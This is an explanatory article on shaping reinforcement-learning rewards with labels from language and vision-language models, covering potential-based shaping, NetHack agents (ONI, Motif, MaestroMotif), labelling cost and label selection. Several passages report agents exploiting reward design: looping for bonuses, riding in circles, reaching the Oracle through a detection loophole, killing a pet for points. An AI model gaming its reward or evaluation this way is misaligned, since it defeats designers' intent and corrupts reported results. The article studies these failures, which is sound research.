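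The count has a large effect, but the labels also contribute. A reward that shrinks with repetition is a kind of novelty bonus, and it would push the agent towards new messages even if the labels were meaningless. Klissarov and colleagues tested whether this bonus alone was enough by giving every message a reward of 1 instead of a score from the annotator. The resulting agents were not competitive with Motif.

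The count is also crude. It treats a second staircase as a repetition of the first, so going down again earns an eighth of the reward even though the agent has made progress. But it counts "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." separately because their texts differ. Counting also makes the reward for an observation depend on the history of the episode, which the agent has to remember to predict the reward for an event.

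### Potential-based shaping

Dividing by the count limits how much one event can pay, but the agent may still do best by collecting many different bonuses instead of finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state $s$ of the environment a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

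$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, illustrates the difference with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as with no added reward. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment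 in which a simulated cyclist received rewards for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The general proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

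The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, and so do those for every later state except the last. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has no control over its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If $\Phi$ were not zero at the end, the agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential, whether or not it had completed the task.

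If the door has a potential of 0.2 while closed and 0.6 while open, and $\gamma = 0.99$, opening it gives a reward of 0.394 and closing it gives −0.402. The discounted sum for opening it and then closing it is about −0.004. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common simplification by showing that single steps in a loop can give positive rewards and that the rewards around a loop need not sum to exactly zero. The result holds because the total shaping reward over the whole episode is the same for every policy.

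Rewards taken directly from labels do not have this form, because the agent gains reward when a helpful caption appears but loses none when it leaves that situation or undoes the event. The terms therefore do not cancel, and the total depends on how many rewarded captions the agent collects. Dividing by the count reduces the total, but it still differs between policies. An agent close to the Oracle could still collect more reward by first hunting for kinds of monster it has not yet killed in this episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which behaviour is best, while bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes.

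Ng and colleagues also traced several well-known failures of added rewards to rewards that lacked the potential form. If a designer knows nothing about the environment, essentially only this form guarantees that an extra reward for each move will preserve the best policy. A reward without this form may still be harmless in a particular task.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how long the agent takes to find it. As *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out, a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment and slow learning without limit.

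*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) uses Q-values to explain why. Q-values are an agent's estimates of the return it will get after taking each action in each state. The paper compares two learners that keep these estimates in a table. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimates for every action in state $s$. Given the same experience, both make exactly the same updates, and with the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about the value of each state, which experience then corrects. If the first guesses are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

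This equivalence holds for tables and may not hold for neural networks, but it suggests what a good potential looks like. If $\Phi(s)$ equalled the highest return the agent could get from $s$, the guess would already be right and the agent would have little left to learn. In an earlier paper, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the extrinsic reward, and that adding a constant to the potential can help. Adding a constant $c$ changes every shaping reward by $(\gamma - 1)c$, so it can affect early exploration even though the potential still ranks the states in the same order.

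Preference labels are a natural source for such a guess. Klissarov and colleagues note that Motif's reward resembles a value function. It scores an open door highly because of what may lie behind it. Such a score fits better as a potential than as a reward, because a reward would credit the agent repeatedly for being in a promising position, while a potential credits it for reaching the position and removes the credit if it retreats.

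Lin's method partly protects the agent from labelling errors. It trains a network on a language model's preferences and rewards the agent with the difference between the new state's score and the previous one's. If the model's labels for two states conflict, their scores move closer together and the reward for moving between them shrinks towards zero. In a test with simulated labels that were right only 60% of the time, labelling each pair ten times took agents in the hardest maze from failure to nearly optimal play. The simulated errors were independent, though, and a real language model may make the same mistake all ten times.

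With one label per pair, Lin's score differences worked better than the scores themselves in most of the maze experiments. In some simulated robot tasks with weaker annotators, the scores themselves did better. The difference omits the discount $\gamma$, so with $\gamma$ below 1 the terms do not fully cancel and the agent earns a little reward for staying in high-scoring states. Müller and Kudenko note that the method can therefore lead to a worse policy. With either kind of reward, Lin subtracted a constant penalty at every step to prevent reward hacking, except in one robot task, where the penalty was on torque instead.

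Shaping in the exact potential form can help an agent find a rare reward, but it cannot define the task. If the environment gives no reward, this shaping gives every policy the same return, so no policy is better than any other.

### A potential learned from a vision-language model

In June 2026, Müller and Kudenko combined exact potential-based shaping with preference labels on images. Their method, VLM-PBRS, first lets a simulated robot explore for 10,000 steps. From then on, every 4,000 steps, it draws 20 random pairs of images from the robot's experience, and a small vision-language model labels which image is closer to the goal. A network $r_\psi$ learns scores from these labels with the Bradley-Terry model, and the potential is

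$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ ends the episode} \\ 0.9\,\text{sigmoid}(r_\psi(s)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so an agent that enters a final goal state earns at least $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, even from a state with the highest possible potential.

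The network keeps changing as new labels come in. After each update, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored steps. Müller and Kudenko rely on an earlier proof that the guarantee also holds for a potential that changes over time, but acknowledge that the changing rewards may slow learning.

They trained agents on the seven table and kitchen tasks from their accuracy test, with five runs for each method. The sparse reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone, with a hand-written reward that used exact distances from the simulator, and with RL-VLM-F, which learned scores from the same kind of labels but added those scores directly to the sparse reward. They measured performance by the discounted return on the sparse reward, so an agent could not improve its result by collecting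 bonuses.

| Task | Correct labels | Labels used as a potential | Labels added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Faster than the sparse and hand-written rewards | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | Faster than the sparse reward | Similar improvement |
| Open a drawer | 48% | Slightly better than the sparse reward | Could fall below the sparse reward |
| Open a door | 49% | Slightly better than the sparse reward | Could fall below the sparse reward |
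| Open a microwave | 75% | Faster than the sparse reward | Similar improvement |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Faster than the sparse reward | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Faster than the sparse reward | Interfered with learning |

With the sparse reward alone, a few runs reached the goal by luck and then learned quickly, while many never reached it. On the button and window tasks, all VLM-PBRS runs came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. In the kitchen, learning was slower and less reliable.

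The last column shows that label accuracy alone does not predict whether a direct reward is safe. Adding the scores directly helped on the window task, where 55% of labels were right, but hindered the burner task, where 70% were. The errors on the burner task may have happened to favour states where the robot could stay without finishing. When the scores are used as a potential, such errors can slow the agent down, but they do not make staying there the best policy.

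To isolate the effect of label accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate. They trained 20 agents at each rate. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% upwards. When every label was wrong, the agents learned more slowly at first than those with the sparse reward, but still learned the task.

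Even these agents eventually did better than the ones with the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping, even in the wrong direction, may make exploration more efficient. Some of the advantage over the sparse reward may therefore not come from the annotator's knowledge. The two setups also stored different numbers of past steps for the agents to learn from, up to a million with the sparse reward and 200,000 with VLM-PBRS. The comparison with RL-VLM-F is better evidence for using labels as a potential, because it used the same store size and the same annotators.

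Later work applied the idea to agents that are themselves language models, with a looser guarantee. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used pretrained models to judge how much of a task an agent had completed in two text-based environments. Seven models correctly picked which of two situations was further along in the task 92.5% of the time on average. To get a number for the potential, Zhao and colleagues used one successful example of each task to write an ordered list of milestones, and a model then matched the agent's situation to a milestone. Models were less accurate at this, averaging 74.7%. In every setting tested, agents trained with the resulting rewards succeeded more often than agents trained only on the final outcome.

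The reward for each step has the potential form, but Zhao and colleagues add up the rewards with a stronger discount, $\gamma\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The potentials cancel as in the original proof only when $\rho$ is 1. With a smaller $\rho$, part of each later potential remains in the sum, so an action gets credit for progress that soon follows it even if the agent later loses that progress. This gives the agent more detailed feedback, but the proof no longer applies. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same compromise as common, because designers rarely know the true potential in a complex environment and often value faster learning more than the proof's guarantee.

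## Why most observations go unlabelled

The share of an agent's experience that an annotator can label depends on the environment, the hardware, the annotator and the prompt. Zheng and colleagues give enough detail in their figures for ONI to calculate this share for NetHack.

### The labelling arithmetic

A training run in ONI covers 2 billion environment steps in 19 to 20 hours, or about 28,000 steps per second. The agent reaches this speed by playing 480 copies of the game at once on a machine with a single graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia A100. A second A100 runs the annotator, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which labels about 810,000 captions in the same time. This is 11.5 labels per second, or one for every 2,500 steps.

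At 11.5 labels per second, ONI's labelling GPU would need about 5.5 years to label 2 billion steps. ONI would need about 2,500 such GPUs to label steps as fast as the agent takes them, in addition to the GPU that trains the agent.

This estimate is somewhat high, because most NetHack screens have no message. Klissarov and colleagues put the share with text at 10% to 20%, and all the empty captions can share one label. That leaves 200 to 400 million captions to label, which would take one GPU 200 to 400 days. Keeping pace would take 250 to 500 GPUs.

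The same rate would be fast enough for the smaller agents described earlier. Labelling all 200,000 training steps of Chu and colleagues' robot arm would take under five hours, and labelling the 10,000 steps of Kwon and colleagues' bargaining agent would take about 15 minutes.

Different hardware changes the share of observations that get labelled, but most still go unlabelled. With an older V100 GPU, ONI's annotator often labels no more than 0.02% of observations. An annotator ten times as fast as the one on the A100 would still label only about 0.4%.

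### What the labels would cost

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. ONI's full prompt for a helpful-or-unhelpful label runs to about 340 words, or roughly 450 tokens. The answer, with its summary of NetHack, its one-sentence analysis and its label, might add 150. At 600 tokens per label, the totals are:

| What the annotator labels | Labels | Time on one A100 | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million tokens |
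|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 billion | 5.5 years | 1.2 trillion | $1.2 million |
| Every step with text | 200 to 400 million | 200 to 400 days | 120 to 240 billion | $120,000 to $240,000 |
| What ONI labels | 810,000 | 19 to 20 hours | 490 million | $490 |
| 70,000 different captions, once each | 70,000 | 1.7 hours | 42 million | $42 |

The $1 price is a round figure for illustration. Actual prices vary widely, and providers often charge more for output than for input. The costs in the last column are proportional to the price, so at 10 cents each would be a tenth as large.

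ONI runs the annotator on its own GPU, so there is no per-token charge. At 11.5 labels per second, the GPU processes about 25 million tokens an hour. Buying those tokens at $1 per million would cost about $25, so a dedicated GPU is cheaper if it stays busy and costs less than $25 an hour.

Most projects therefore lack the resources to label every step, but they could label as much as ONI does. The last row of the table shows how much a system could save by never labelling the same text twice.

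### Reusing labels for repeated captions

ONI's retrieval and classification versions do not send a caption to the annotator again once it has a label. If "You find a hidden passage." appears 50,000 times in a run, one query can supply the reward for nearly all of them. The labels therefore cover much more than 0.04% of the agent's experience. The empty caption alone accounts for 80% to 90% of screens if Klissarov and colleagues' estimate holds for ONI's agents.

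The number of different captions the agent sees is less clear. ONI labels about 810,000 captions in a run, so the number would be at least that high if none were repeated. But when Zheng and colleagues kept a list of captions without duplicates for the ranking version, it stopped growing at about 70,000.

One possible explanation is that the list of 70,000 came from an agent that failed to learn. An agent that survives longer and goes deeper meets new monsters and objects, which produce new messages. Another possible explanation is that messages combine, so killing a newt and picking up gold can produce many different texts.

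The 810,000 may also include repeats. When the agent sees an unlabelled caption, the caption joins the annotator's queue, and its label comes back later. With 480 games running at once, the same new caption could enter the queue several times before the first label arrives. If the system does not remove these copies, the annotator labels the same caption more than once.

The published plots do not show whether 810,000 is the number of labels or the number of different captions. The scale for the number of labels runs to about 800,000 in one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments and to only about 200,000 in another, so the count depends on the set-up or on what they counted. The safest reading is that the annotator produced 810,000 labels and that the number of different captions is unknown but at least in the tens of thousands.

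Preference labels are harder to reuse, because the annotator judges captions in pairs. A list of 70,000 captions contains about 2.4 billion possible pairs, more than the number of steps in the run. Most pairs drawn from it will be new, so a stored label will rarely be useful.

Removing duplicates can even do harm, as it did for the failed ranking agent. If 70,000 different captions are equally likely to be drawn, a pair has a 1 in 35,000 chance of including the blank caption, so only about 11 of 400,000 labelled pairs would include it. The reward for the most common observation in the game would then depend on those few labels, while thousands of other pairs would compare messages the agent might never see again.

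This calculation fits Zheng and colleagues' suspicion about the blank caption's score, which they did not test directly. Keeping the duplicates let the agent learn but required many similar queries. A system can safely reuse a label instead of requesting it again, but the reward model must still be trained on common captions often.

### How few labels are enough

Zheng and colleagues tested whether more labels would help by running the annotator on one or four V100 GPUs. They trained agents on the score and Oracle tasks with all three versions of the reward function. Four GPUs produced about twice as many labels as one, but the agents did not perform significantly better. Replacing the V100 with the faster A100 also made little difference in a separate comparison for the classification version.

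They conclude that many of the labels may be redundant. But something else, such as the policy network or the difficulty of surviving in the dungeon, may have limited the agents, in which case better rewards would not have improved the results.

In a second test, Zheng and colleagues randomly discarded 90% or 99% of the annotator's labels before the reward function used them, then trained agents on the Oracle task. With only 1% of the labels, the retrieval version's performance collapsed, while the classification version did about as well as it had with all of them.

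Retrieval gives no reward for an unlabelled caption, so when most labels are missing, the agent has little more than the sparse reward to learn from. A classifier can predict the missing labels, which is easy in NetHack because many messages follow a template in which only the monster's name changes.

If the full run had 810,000 labels, 1% would be about 8,100, which the annotator could produce in 12 minutes. If it had 200,000, as the scale of the plot suggests, 1% would be about 2,000. In either case, a person could check a good part of the labels by hand.

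However, the test does not show that 12 minutes of labelling at the start of training would be enough. The surviving labels came from the whole run, so they included captions that the agent met only after it had learned to go deeper. Under ONI's rules, a caption stays unlabelled if the program discards its label, so it may return to the queue. Common captions would then often get a label eventually, and the test would mainly have removed labels for rare ones. The result also comes from one task, and an agent that reached later parts of the game would meet messages less like the early ones.

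A reward model that generalises must also be fast, because it has to score the agent's observations throughout training. Zheng and colleagues' comparison method rewards captions for resembling the goal. They tried measuring the resemblance with a sentence-embedding model, which converts a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Although such models are usually much smaller than an 8-billion-parameter annotator, this one slowed the system on a V100 from 28,000 steps per second to 1,400, even when the program stored each caption's numbers for reuse. Recomputing them every time made the system about 100 times slower than before.

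A run of 2 billion steps would take more than two weeks at 1,400 steps per second and almost three months at 280, instead of 20 hours. Zheng and colleagues switched to adding up stored numbers for individual words, which is fast but ignores word order. Training and using ONI's own small classifier lowers the average speed from 30,000 steps per second to 26,000, a modest slowdown given how many fewer labels it needs.

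### Shorter prompts and several questions at once

Each label can also take less time to produce. In ONI, a caption of perhaps ten tokens sits in a prompt of about 450, and the rest of the prompt never changes. The annotator begins each answer with background on NetHack, so it generates much the same explanation hundreds of thousands of times. A designer could write this explanation once and include it in the prompt. Models generally process input faster than they produce output, so this should save time even though the prompt gets longer.

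Putting several captions in one prompt would also save tokens. With ten captions, the 440 tokens of fixed instructions would average 44 per caption, and the annotator would generate one explanation of NetHack instead of ten. Both changes could make the labels worse. In image tests by Chen and colleagues, asking for a description before the verdict greatly improved one model's accuracy and reduced another's, so a shorter prompt needs its own accuracy check.

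In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) measured this trade-off for images. They recorded 5,500 frames (about four and a half minutes) of the racing game Trackmania. A person watched the recording at half speed and marked the frames in which the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a side barrier. Vision-language models received five frames at a time and rated their confidence that each of these conditions was true from 0 to 100.

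Schmid and Frosio scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of actual events that the model finds. A perfect score is 100. The car was moving forward in about 87% of frames, so a model that always said it was would score 93, and several models did little more than that. The other two questions are more informative, because always answering yes would score about 71 on the middle-of-the-road question and about 20 on the barrier question.

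| Model | Resolution | Tokens per question | Middle of the road (F1) | Hitting the barrier (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 512 | 1,657 | 81 | 70 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 256 | 696 | 82 | 69 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 128 | 456 | 79 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 | 512 | 1,456 | 79 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 | 256 | 496 | 78 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 128 | 496 | 79 | 35 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 512 | 434 | 76 | 21 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 256 | 434 | 76 | 28 |
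| Nemotron2-12B | 128 | 434 | 77 | 43 |

For ChatGPT-5.4, halving the resolution from 512 to 256 cut the tokens by more than half and barely changed the scores. Halving it again to 128 saved far fewer tokens and made the model miss most of the collisions, probably because the gap between car and barrier is only a few pixels wide at that size. The model still judged the car's position on the road nearly as well at 128, because the position is visible even in a small image.

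Schmid and Frosio conclude that images with more pixels give better results but use more tokens. Their figures support this for ChatGPT-5.4 but not for every model. Nemotron2-12B used the same number of tokens at all three resolutions and detected collisions best at the lowest one. A designer would have to test each combination of model, question and resolution.

They also tried batching, in which one prompt asks all three questions about the same frames. Images account for most of the tokens at the highest resolution, so sending them once instead of three times should save up to two thirds of the tokens. Batching did use fewer tokens, but the questions interfered with one another and the answers generally became less accurate.

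A small correction model recovered the loss. It adjusts the answer to each question using the answers to the other two, since a car that is hitting a barrier is unlikely to be in the middle of the road. Batching with this correction gave the best balance between accuracy and token use. Even without batching, the correction raised ChatGPT-5.4's score from 81 to 90 on the middle-of-the-road question and from 70 to 76 on the barrier question. The model has to be trained on human labels, and Schmid and Frosio used half of their recording for this. They also kept the version that did best on the other half, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

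Scores fell when each prompt included more frames, probably because the right answer can change partway through a longer clip.

These results come from one short recording with one human annotator, and Trackmania has clean, simple graphics. In Wreckfest, a demolition-derby game with crowded scenes and a view from inside the car, three models scored between 11 and 16 for detecting barrier hits. Labels that poor are not worth using, however many tokens are saved. Besides accuracy and price, the choice of annotator depends on terms of service. ChatGPT-5.4 was the best model on average, but Schmid and Frosio note that its terms forbid using its output to train other AI systems, and they consider Qwen3.5 and Kimi-k2.5 more practical.

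Even the efficient settings require too much compute to label every observation. Consecutive clips share one frame, so each prompt covers four new ones. A prompt uses 696 tokens, or 174 per new frame, to answer a single question. Labelling two billion frames this way would take about 350 billion tokens.

### Choosing what to label

If the annotator can label only a few observations, a system can try to pick the ones that would improve the reward model most. ONI's retrieval and classification versions instead send the newest unlabelled caption first, which Zheng and colleagues chose for simplicity. They suggest that a future version could pick captions for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

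Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did something similar at Google DeepMind for a language model that answers chat prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, but the system could get a preference label for only one pair. To choose that pair, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicted which response the annotator would prefer. The system picked the pair on which these predictions varied most.

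Disagreement between the networks is a better guide to which pairs are worth labelling than an average prediction near 50%. Suppose all 100 networks predict that the annotator will choose the first response with a probability of 0.5. The two responses are probably about equally good, so the label would be close to random. If half of the networks predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is also 0.5, but one group must be badly wrong, and a label will help to show which.

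One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", where choosing between them shows which answer is right.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched a standard method that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its labels on responses from the original model, then trained a reward model and then the language model. The new system updated both models after every 64 labels, so later labels were for responses from the improved model. It also added a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevented a collapse in performance that had affected earlier methods of this kind. These changes contributed to the tenfold saving, so choosing informative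 pairs accounts for only part of it. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing informative examples reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

They also project, by extrapolating from curves fitted to their results, that their method would need only 1 million labels to match the standard method with 1 billion. The experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels, so the curve for the standard method has to extend to about 5,000 times as many labels as were tested.

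The labels came from a simulator, which was a larger reward model trained on real human preferences. The same simulator scored the final responses, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when an annotator's mistakes make the labels differ from the evaluation standard. The task was also quite different from NetHack, since each response received its reward immediately, with no long sequence of actions.

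A system like ONI could also use uncertainty to choose which captions to label, but uncertainty alone might be a poor guide. The reward model is likely to be most uncertain about rare and unusual captions. Labelling those first would repeat the problem with the ranking agent without duplicates, which learned too little about common captions. A more useful rule would consider both how uncertain the reward model is about a caption and how often the agent sees it.

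A system can also decide whether to ask at all. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) studies language-model agents that can ask a second model, the critic, for advice before they act. In principle, the agent should ask when the expected benefit of the advice exceeds its cost. The benefit is hard to calculate, so the system estimates it from the probabilities that the agent assigns to the available actions. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for how widely the probabilities are spread, and adds 1 if the two most likely actions are nearly tied. The agent asks only if the total exceeds a threshold, which the designer can raise when advice is expensive.

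On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, this system raised the success rate from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as ReAct, a common type of agent without a critic. The agent also trained on its own successful attempts, so not all of the improvement comes from choosing when to ask the critic. Park and colleagues used the critic to advise on actions, not to give rewards, but a system could weigh the benefit of a label against the tokens it uses in the same way. Like theirs, that system would not ask for help when the agent is confident and wrong.

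## Labelling a dataset before training: Motif

A slow annotator does not delay a fast agent if it finishes labelling before the agent starts to train. Motif, which Klissarov and colleagues released in 2023, was the first system to work this way for an agent that trains for billions of steps. In its three stages, a language model labels pairs of observations from a stored dataset, a reward model learns from the labels, and an agent trains on the reward model's output. During the last stage, the reward model stays fixed and the program never queries the language model.

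### The three stages

The stored observations came from other agents. Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard NetHack agent for a billion steps to maximise the game score, and recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps so that the recordings covered different levels of skill. They repeated this with ten random seeds, for a total of about 10,000 episodes. The dataset contains about 10 million observations but does not include the agents' actions or rewards.

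A program drew 500,000 pairs from these observations for the annotator, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The dataset probably has a much larger share of screens with text than an agent normally sees, because only 5% to 10% of the pairs had two identical captions. If 80% of the stored screens had been blank, as in ordinary play, nearly two thirds of the pairs would have had two blank captions.

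Klissarov and colleagues roughly estimate on their code page that the 70-billion-parameter model takes 72 GPU-hours to label 100,000 pairs on V100 GPUs. Labelling 500,000 pairs would therefore take about 360 GPU-hours, or 45 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The 7-billion-parameter model takes about 32 GPU-hours per 100,000 pairs, so using a model a tenth of the size saves only a little over half of the computing time.

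In the second stage, the reward model learns a score for each message from the preference labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss. It trains on 80% of the labelled pairs, and its performance on the other 20% stopped improving after about ten passes through the data. The designer can inspect the finished reward before any agent trains on it. When Klissarov and colleagues used the reward to rank messages kept out of training, longer messages generally ranked higher.

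In the third stage, a new agent plays 480 copies of the game at once and trains with PPO on a weighted sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. With the published settings, a run lasts 2 billion steps. The training software handles about 20,000 steps per second on one V100 and 20 processor cores, so a run takes roughly 28 hours.

The main experiments used the same set of labels for all five tasks, with ten runs per task. If every run lasted 2 billion steps, these labels supplied the intrinsic reward for 100 billion steps, or 200,000 steps per label. Changing the goal in the prompt requires new labels, but the designer can reuse the same pairs.

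### Results on five tasks

The first task is to maximise the game score. In the other four, the agent receives 50 points for reaching the second, third or fourth dungeon level or for finding the Oracle, and nothing otherwise. Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with an agent trained on the game's reward alone and with one that also received a novelty reward from random network distillation.

| Task | Game's reward alone | Game's reward plus novelty | Motif |
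|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | Baseline | Little or no gain | Above the baseline with the intrinsic reward alone, highest with both rewards |
| Reach level 2 | Learns more slowly than Motif | Highest final success rate | Learns fastest |
| Reach level 3 | 0% | 0% | Clear progress with the intrinsic reward alone, more with both |
| Reach level 4 | 0% | 0% | Clear progress with the intrinsic reward alone, more with both |
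| Find the Oracle | 0% | No meaningful progress | About 30% with both rewards |

Motif's advantage is largest where the game's reward is rare. An agent often reaches the second level by luck, so it can learn that task without help, and the novelty reward led to a better final result there than Motif did. Before Motif, nobody had reported meaningful progress on the Oracle task without human demonstrations, but most of Motif's successes there came from a loophole in how the environment detects the Oracle.

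Poor tuning of the novelty reward is unlikely to explain the gap. Klissarov and colleagues tried six weights for it and tested two other novelty methods. Some of their comparison methods made gains on the fourth-level task, but none made meaningful progress towards the Oracle or significantly improved the score.

Motif again did well on the tasks with rare rewards when Zheng and colleagues reran it with Llama 3.1. Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang worked on both projects, so the replication was not fully independent.

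### Why the labels beat the score

In the most surprising result, the agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier case of this in a complex task where the environment gives frequent rewards.

The agent trained on the score rushes down the dungeon for the points and gold on new levels, while the agent trained on the intrinsic reward kills more monsters, gains more experience levels and survives longer. An agent trained on both rewards learns to fight well and then takes more risks, so it dies sooner than the intrinsic-only agent but collects more gold and points.

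The score also rewards some actions that most players would avoid. An agent trained on the score kills its own pet 99.4% of the time, because this earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could score from. An agent trained with Motif's intrinsic reward kills its pet 33.4% of the time, though the rate varies widely between runs.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of Motif's success to its labels rewarding events that are likely to lead to progress, such as opening a door. An agent trained on the score receives points only once it reaches gold or a staircase beyond the door, perhaps hundreds of steps later. PPO estimates advantages over a limited stretch of play. If the points come after that stretch, opening the door gets credit only if the value function has already learned that open doors are promising. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens, so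 the agent can learn from it immediately.

Novelty rewards are delayed just as the score is, because the agent receives them for entering an unfamiliar room and must discover for itself that doors lead to such rooms.

Other work fits this explanation. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with reusable skills, describes a high correlation between rewards from language-model feedback and value functions that agents learn from experience. Klissarov and colleagues compared rewards across several environments in 2024 and also concluded that such rewards can help with exploration and credit assignment. Neither finding isolates the effect of timing in NetHack. A direct test would delay the reward for a door until the agent had found something behind it, and compare the results.

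One Motif experiment shows that the game score is a poor training signal for this agent. Agents scored highest when the game score and the reward learned from the language model's labels had similar weights. As Klissarov and colleagues increased the weight on the game score, the agents' scores tended to fall, eventually to the level of an agent trained on the game score alone.

The intrinsic-only agent benefited indirectly from the score. The default prompt included an instruction to prefer play that maximises the score, and the stored observations came from agents trained on it. The prompt is the smaller concern, because agents still scored well when the annotator received no goal. The source of the observations matters more for anyone who wants to use Motif in an environment without a frequent reward.

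### What the stored dataset costs

Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to this design. The first is that Motif is most useful when the task's own reward is rare, but its dataset came from agents that learned from a frequent reward. For the Oracle task, the designer first had to train agents on the game score. In an environment without such a score, the agents might learn nothing and never get far enough to record useful events.

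Collecting the data also takes many steps. Zheng and colleagues count one billion extra steps, but the data came from ten seeds of a billion steps each, or ten billion in total. That is five times as many as one final training run uses, although all the later experiments could share the data.

Their second objection is that the stages run one after another. At the speeds given above, a billion steps of data collection take about 14 hours if all ten seeds run at the same time. Labelling then takes 45 hours on eight GPUs, and the final training run takes 28 hours. The total is about three and a half days, plus the time to train the reward model. The agent the designer wants learns only during the last 28 hours.

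Because the reward model is fixed, it also cannot learn from what the new agent discovers. Motif's agents did much better than the agents in the dataset, sometimes doubling their performance. They may see messages that are rare or missing in the dataset, and the reward model has to estimate the value of these messages from similar text. Klissarov and colleagues did not update the reward model during training because they wanted to keep the method simple.

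Motif also tests how good the dataset has to be. One experiment removed every pair with an observation from an episode that scored above a limit. With a limit of 700 points, about 100,000 pairs remained and the trained agents did only slightly worse. With a limit of 400, a few tens of thousands remained and performance collapsed. Another experiment removed episodes with unusually high or low scores to make the data less varied. Dropping the top and bottom 25% did little harm, but dropping 35% at each end caused a similar collapse.

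The designer could therefore cut the labelling time on eight GPUs from 45 hours to about nine by labelling only 100,000 pairs, which the code page suggests is enough to roughly reproduce most of the results. But each filter reduced the number of pairs as well as their quality or variety, so the experiments don't show which reduction caused the collapse. They also don't show that recordings of an untrained agent would work, since even the low-scoring episodes came from training on the score.

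One possible answer to the first objection is to use existing recordings. Motif needs only observations with captions, and the players need not be experts as long as the recordings cover enough of the environment. Klissarov and colleagues suggest videos of people playing games, which are often easier to find than records of the players' keystrokes. An agent that copies the behaviour in such recordings rarely outperforms the recorded player. Motif uses the recordings only to learn which events are good, so its agent can find better ways to reach those events.

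The original experiments did not test human recordings. They also would not solve the problem in an environment that nobody has recorded.

### Separate skills: MaestroMotif

A single reward function is poorly suited to a task with several steps, such as gaining experience on the first level, then finding a shop and selling something there. The value of going downstairs depends on which step the agent has reached. In a follow-up, *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2025) trained several skills with separate rewards and used code to choose between them.

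The researchers described five skills in a sentence or two each. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down or up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B labelled pairs of observations according to the description, and a reward model learned from those labels.

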